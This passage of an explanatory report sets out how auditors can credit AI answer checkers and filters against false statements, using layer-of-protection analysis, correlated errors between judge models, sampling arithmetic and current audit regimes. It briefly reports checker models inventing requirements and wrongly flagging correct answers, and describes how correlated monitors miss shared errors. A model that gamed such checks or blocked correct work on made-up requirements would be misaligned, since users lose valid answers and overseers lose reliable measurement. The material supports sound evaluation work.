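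Some of the older cases also involved no broken part. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from incomplete requirements, and that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual. MCAS, for example, worked as Boeing had designed it to. A groundedness check also works as designed when it approves a claim copied from an outdated document.

Tesla's Autopilot is the most like a chatbot of the four. It faces an almost unlimited variety of situations, its maker can change it overnight, and it relies on the user to catch its mistakes. These features are probably part of the reason the evidence that its added protection works is the weakest of the four.

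However, AI companies can test a patch much more easily than Boeing or Tesla could. NHTSA had to wait for people to crash, but an AI provider can run 10,000 saved questions overnight, with the patch on and off, without harming anyone. It can repeat the test whenever the model or the documents change. It can also grade a random sample of real answers every week, which would catch many of the errors that users never notice. Because these checks are so easy to run, a provider has little excuse for not knowing whether its patch works. AI companies can also correct faults faster. OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o in about a day, while Boeing needed 20 months to get the 737 MAX back into the air.

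## How much credit should an auditor give a patch?

An auditor should credit a patch with the share of errors it stops in the product people use, which can be much smaller than the share it stops in a laboratory. Chemical engineers judge alarms and shut-off valves with a standard method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which gives a safeguard full credit only if it meets four conditions. A typical answer check would have trouble meeting at least two of them.

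### How chemical plants count safeguards

GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* gives the example of a high-pressure separator, a vessel that contains liquid under pressure. If the liquid level drops too far, the pressure can escape into downstream equipment and burst it. A controller monitors the level and closes a valve when the level gets too low. Because the controller might fail, the plant also has a separate low-level alarm.

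Engineers who use LOPA estimate how often the controller will fail and how likely the alarm is to fail when the plant needs it, which is called the alarm's probability of failure on demand. If the controller fails once every ten years and the alarm fails one time in ten, the equipment bursts about once in 100 years. Adding a relief valve that fails one time in 100 would reduce that to about once in 10,000 years. The company compares the result with the risk it is prepared to accept. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (Dowell, 2010) explains that the analysis can also show how much more protection the plant needs.

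The alarm counts only because it meets the four conditions in iFactory's *LOPA Layer of Protection Analysis for Oil and Gas Facilities*: it is specific, independent, dependable and auditable. It is specific because it measures the liquid level, which is what goes wrong. It is independent because it has its own hardware and connections to the vessel, so it still works when the controller fails. GE treats it as dependable because it is available at least 90% of the time, and as auditable because staff can inspect it routinely. A safeguard that fails any of these conditions gets much less credit or none.

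Primatech, a process safety firm, says mistakes in deciding which safeguards qualify are common. It points out that the same safeguard may count in one accident scenario and not in another. Similarly, an auditor could give a groundedness check credit against an invented warranty term, but not against a mistake in the warranty document.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPA* requires a protection layer to be independent of the event that starts the accident and of the other layers. For an answer check, that event is the model's false statement. A model's check of its own answers would probably fail this condition, because whatever led the model to write a false statement may also lead it to approve the statement.

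A chemical engineer would also find most answer checks too unreliable. iFactory lists failure probabilities from 0.1 for the weakest credited layer to 0.00001 for the strongest. A checker that misses one error in five has a failure probability of 0.2, so it wouldn't qualify even on its laboratory results.

That standard is too strict for most AI products. LOPA deals with rare and violent accidents, and its estimates are rough powers of ten because plants seldom have enough failures to measure. An AI provider can run its checker on thousands of answers, so an auditor can give partial credit for a measured effect. But the auditor still has to ask whether the checker is independent of the model.

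### Failures with a common cause

Engineers can multiply failure probabilities only if the layers fail independently. Two safeguards that each fail one time in 100 should both fail one time in 10,000. But one time in 1,000, something might disable both at once, such as a power cut. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, adds a term for such common causes. The calculation becomes

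> chance that both fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

where *c* is the chance of the common cause, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances that each safeguard fails for its own reasons. In this example, the result is about 0.0011, or eleven times the simple product. Nearly all of it comes from the power cut, so improving either safeguard would hardly help. On the 737 MAX, the common cause was a single faulty vane, which triggered the software and also set off the alarms that distracted the crew.

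*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that ten safety techniques protect no better than one if their failures are perfectly correlated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. This tendency was substantially stronger for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A provider that checks its model with a larger one from the same family may therefore get a checker that is more accurate but less independent.

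In November 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reported a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of 15 open models that judged the same claims. If two models each misjudge 10% of claims and their errors are independent, the second misjudges 10% of the claims that the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.25, that share more than triples, to 32.5%. The correlation may be higher when one model checks text that another has written.

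In the same paper, probes were used to read the models' internal activity instead of relying on their answers. The share of false claims on which two models wrongly agreed fell from 13.3% to 9.1% because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were still at least as correlated as those of the answers, at 0.28.

A different kind of checker isn't necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model, Jev, made confidently. The cause is unclear. Both kinds of judge may have learned similar habits in training, or the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions.

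The low error overlap reported in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) may well be consistent with these findings. The paper tested three leading models from different companies (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) as checkers, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But errors with a low overlap can still be substantially correlated. Suppose two checkers each err 10% of the time, and define the overlap as the errors both make divided by the errors either makes. The overlap would be about 5% if the checkers were independent, and about 19% if their errors had a correlation of 0.25. A checker from another company can catch many errors that the first model misses, but an auditor shouldn't treat the two as independent.

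### Working out the credit

If a model gives false answers to 8% of questions and a checker catches 80% of false answers in the laboratory, simple multiplication gives a remaining false-answer rate of 8% × 0.2, or 1.6%.

Laboratory errors may be easier to catch than real ones, for example because researchers planted them. Suppose the model makes errors in 8% of its answers, and half of those errors come from a weakness the checker shares. If the checker catches only 20% of that half and 80% of the other, errors get through in 3.2% and 0.8% of answers, or 4.0% in total.

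The checker may also time out, or the provider may skip it at busy times. If it runs on 90% of traffic, the error rate is 0.9 × 4.0% + 0.1 × 8%, or 4.4%.

| Assumption | False answers that reach users, per 10,000 questions | Share of errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 800 | 0% |
| Laboratory result | 160 | 80% |
| Half the errors are shared | 400 | 50% |
| The checker also runs on only 90% of traffic | 440 | 45% |

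The auditor should therefore credit this checker with stopping 45% of errors instead of 80%. The provider could reduce false answers to 360 per 10,000 questions by withholding answers whenever the checker is down, but 1,000 people would then get no answer.

A second checker with the same weakness would help very little. If both always ran, simple multiplication would give 8% × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.32%. But if the second checker catches only the shared errors that the first has already caught, the 3.2% stays and only the other 0.8% shrinks, to 0.16%. The real rate is then 3.36%, more than ten times the calculated one. Adding more such checkers could never bring the rate below 3.2%, a limit that *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls a blind-spot ceiling.

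An auditor can measure the checker's catch rate without working out which errors it shares with the model. They can grade a random sample of the model's real answers before the checker sees them, then run the checker on the false ones. In a sample of 5,000 answers from this model, about 400 would be false and the checker would catch about 200 of them, giving a catch rate of 50% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Researchers can't skip the grading because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* notes, measuring shared errors usually requires knowing the right answers.

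The checker will also flag some correct answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that checkers sometimes invent requirements, such as particular wording, and that GPT-5.4 often did so on coding tasks. If the checker in the example wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers it sees, it withholds 414 correct answers per 10,000 questions and only 360 false ones. Users then receive 9,226 answers, 440 of them false, so the error rate is 4.4% of questions asked but 4.8% of answers received.

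Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the product. The checker does more good than harm if a false answer is more than 1.15 times as bad as a missing one (414 divided by 360). That is surely true of drug doses but may not be of film recommendations.

### How many outputs to check

If a product gives false answers with probability *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who finds none can rule out, at 95% confidence, any error rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

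> *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So 150 answers without an error support a rate below 2%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%.

Pieces Technologies advertised to hospitals a rate of fewer than one severe error in 100,000 summaries. To support that rate, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of reading, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers found one severe error, they would need about 474,000 summaries to support the same rate. If they noticed only half of the severe errors, they would need 600,000 summaries even if they found none.

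A provider might try to show that severe errors reach users less than once in 100,000 answers with less grading, by testing the model and its checker separately. It could show with 3,000 answers that the model makes a severe error less than once in 1,000 answers, and with 300 planted errors that the checker misses fewer than one in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 100,000. But if 5% of the model's real errors are of a kind the checker always misses, the true rate could be about six in 100,000. To rule this out, the provider would have to test the checker on 300 real errors. Collecting that many from a model that makes one error in 1,000 answers means grading about 300,000 answers, about as many as it would take to test the model and checker together.

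Most claims are less ambitious and much easier to check. The provider of the invented warranty assistant claimed an error rate of at most 2% and graded 5,000 answers. Those answers support the claim at 95% confidence only if they contain no more than about 83 errors, or 1.7%. With 100 errors, the measured rate would be 2%, but the true rate could easily be a little higher.

A large sample can contain too few questions on one topic. If only 50 of the 5,000 questions concerned hearing aids and the assistant got all 50 right, the auditor could conclude only that its error rate on that topic is below 6%. An auditor should sample more questions on the topics where errors would do the most harm.

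### Tests an auditor can run

The calculation is unreliable if providers measure its inputs badly. The table lists tests that would expose the most common problems. Researchers have published versions of most of these tests, and the rest are inferences from the evidence.

| Test | Problem it can expose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the patch with greedy decoding | The gain comes from a weak baseline | Published experiments |
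| Compare the patch with a placebo | The gain comes from a side effect | Published experiments; the versions for answer checks are inference |
| Run the same questions with the patch on and off | The patch spoils answers that were correct | Published experiments; counting changes in both directions as an audit rule is inference |
| Try other models and other data | The gain is limited to one model or benchmark | Published experiments |
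| Test the whole configuration | One part of the product weakens another | Published experiments and guidance |
| Prove that the patch is running | Outages and skipped checks | Inference from LOPA |
| Retest after every model update | The result describes an old product | Published guidance recommends regular retesting; "every update" is inference |

The comparison with greedy decoding matters most when the patch is a decoding rule. Bendre and colleagues needed both that comparison and a placebo to show that the improvement didn't come from the contrast in contrastive decoding.

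Auditors can use placebos for other patches too. For an answer check, the simplest placebo withholds the same number of answers at random. In the worked example, this would remove about 62 false answers per 10,000 questions, compared with 360 for the checker, so the checker clearly does better than chance. A tougher placebo would withhold the longest answers, which have more room for mistakes. If it did as well as the checker, the provider could replace the second model with a length limit. For retrieval, the placebo could be irrelevant documents of the same length.

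Comparing individual answers to the same questions with the patch on and off shows more than comparing the two averages. Suppose a patch cuts false answers in a set of 5,000 from 400 to 350. It might have corrected 60 answers and spoiled 10, or corrected 300 and spoiled 250. The averages are the same in both cases, but the second patch would give 250 people a false answer they wouldn't otherwise have had. Its net gain is also close to what chance could produce. If the product uses sampling, some answers will change between runs even without the patch, so the auditor should first run the unpatched product twice to count them.

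The whole configuration includes the documents, system prompt, decoding settings and other patches, all as customers get them. An and colleagues found that safe models can become less safe with retrieval, which is reason enough to test the parts together. Testing each patch alone still helps identify which one caused a gain.

To verify that a checker is running, an auditor can compare the number of answers the product gave with the number of checks in its logs. If the product gave a million answers and the logs contain 900,000 checks, a tenth of the answers went unchecked. The auditor can also regularly send the live checker a statement that its source doesn't support and confirm that the checker blocks it.

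When retesting after an update, the provider can reuse its saved questions but needs some new ones each time, because developers may tune the product to the old ones. Changing the document index or the system prompt should also trigger a retest.

### The weights or the whole system?

Some auditors might prefer to credit only the weights, because a provider can remove a patch, and a customer who builds another product on the same model might never install the patch. A result measured on the weights alone remains valid as long as the provider uses the same weights under the same conditions.

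The opposite position is that an auditor should credit the whole system, since that is what people use. Even a test of the weights has to use some decoding rule. Testing the weights alone also isn't always the cautious option, since it would have overstated the safety of Llama 3 8B with retrieval.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as an open question whether training methods such as refusal training and RLHF can reliably address problems with robustness and with the goals a model learns. To be consistent, an auditor who gives patches no credit because they are unreliable would also have to demand strong evidence for training fixes.

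*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, allows for both positions in its treatment of misuse. It describes one type of safety case based on the model's limited abilities and another based on measures that control a model with dangerous abilities. The two types support different claims. The same distinction applies to false statements, as the worked example of the model and checker shows.

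| Claim | What the auditor should credit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Our assistant gives false answers to under 5% of questions" | The whole system | True, at 4.4% |
| "Our downloadable model gives false answers to under 5% of questions" | The weights, with a stated decoding rule | False, at 8% |
| "Our assistant stays under 5% even when the checker is down" | The system with the checker off | False, unless the assistant stops answering |

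When a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, the provider can't control whether users apply its patches. Users can leave out a filter that came with the model, or never learn that it existed. The provider should therefore get no credit for the filter in a safety claim about the downloadable model, though it can still get credit for the version on its own website, where the filter always runs. Even a claim about the weights covers only the original file, because users can retrain the model.

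When a model is sold through an API, an auditor can credit a filter that runs on the provider's servers and that customers can't switch off, but not the system prompt in the provider's own chat app, because API calls don't use it.

Publishing separate figures for the model and the product would settle much of the disagreement. A buyer who sees 8% for the model and 4.4% for the product can tell how much depends on the checker and ask what happens when the checker fails.

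### What current audits cover

Current audit schemes mostly credit the whole system, but they concentrate on misuse and large-scale dangers instead of everyday false statements.

The most detailed guidance comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, including any assumptions.
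2. List the safeguards in the deployed system.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The list of safeguards should include any that keep the others effective over time. Outside parties should gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's. The five steps would suit a claim about hallucinations, although they don't include a placebo control. Misuse testers have less need for one because they measure how hard it is to get harmful help, and a filter that makes this hard works whatever the mechanism.

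The AI Security Institute and several partners then showed how to turn such tests into a safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) argues that a hypothetical assistant with safeguards keeps the risk of a large-scale harm below a set threshold. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, according to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, so the example tests components separately and combines the results into an estimate of how much they slow down bad actors. It then uses that estimate in a model of how many people would give up.

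That approach gives credit in units of risk, which is what an auditor needs, but combining separate results raises the same problem as multiplying the failure probabilities of safety layers in a chemical plant. Anyone who adapts it to false statements should test the checker on the model's own errors. The example also includes monitoring after release, so that the developer can act before the risk crosses the threshold. The paper acknowledges that the month it allows for this is arbitrary.

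Under the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), an assessment should include the system architecture and other software around the model, because these can affect how well safeguards work. Companies that sign the code must review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if safeguards have become materially less effective. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reproduces the code's Measure 5.1, which requires appropriate safety mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle". That wording covers both training fixes and patches.

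The Code also states that if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, others should recognize this as an advance in the state of the art. A more efficient patch could qualify, but only with proof that it works as well as the alternative.

The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It deals with "systemic", or large-scale, risks, so a warranty assistant that invents guarantees wouldn't normally qualify. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the AI Act. But the Act's underlying duties are binding, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

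In the US, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised outside audits under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The internal controls must monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An auditor could probably complete such a review without measuring how often a chatbot makes false statements.

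The accord creates no new legal requirements, and its timetable is odd. The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for putting minimum standards for technical controls in place. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound because an auditor who helped design a filter has a reason to find that it works.

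Even a fully independent auditor could give a patch too much credit by accepting the provider's laboratory results. An auditor's independence from the company doesn't make the checker independent of the model, so an audit has to establish both. Desai also describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. That is more frequent than the Code's annual review, but a provider can still change its model or filters several times between tests. A buyer should therefore check that the audit report covers the version now on sale.
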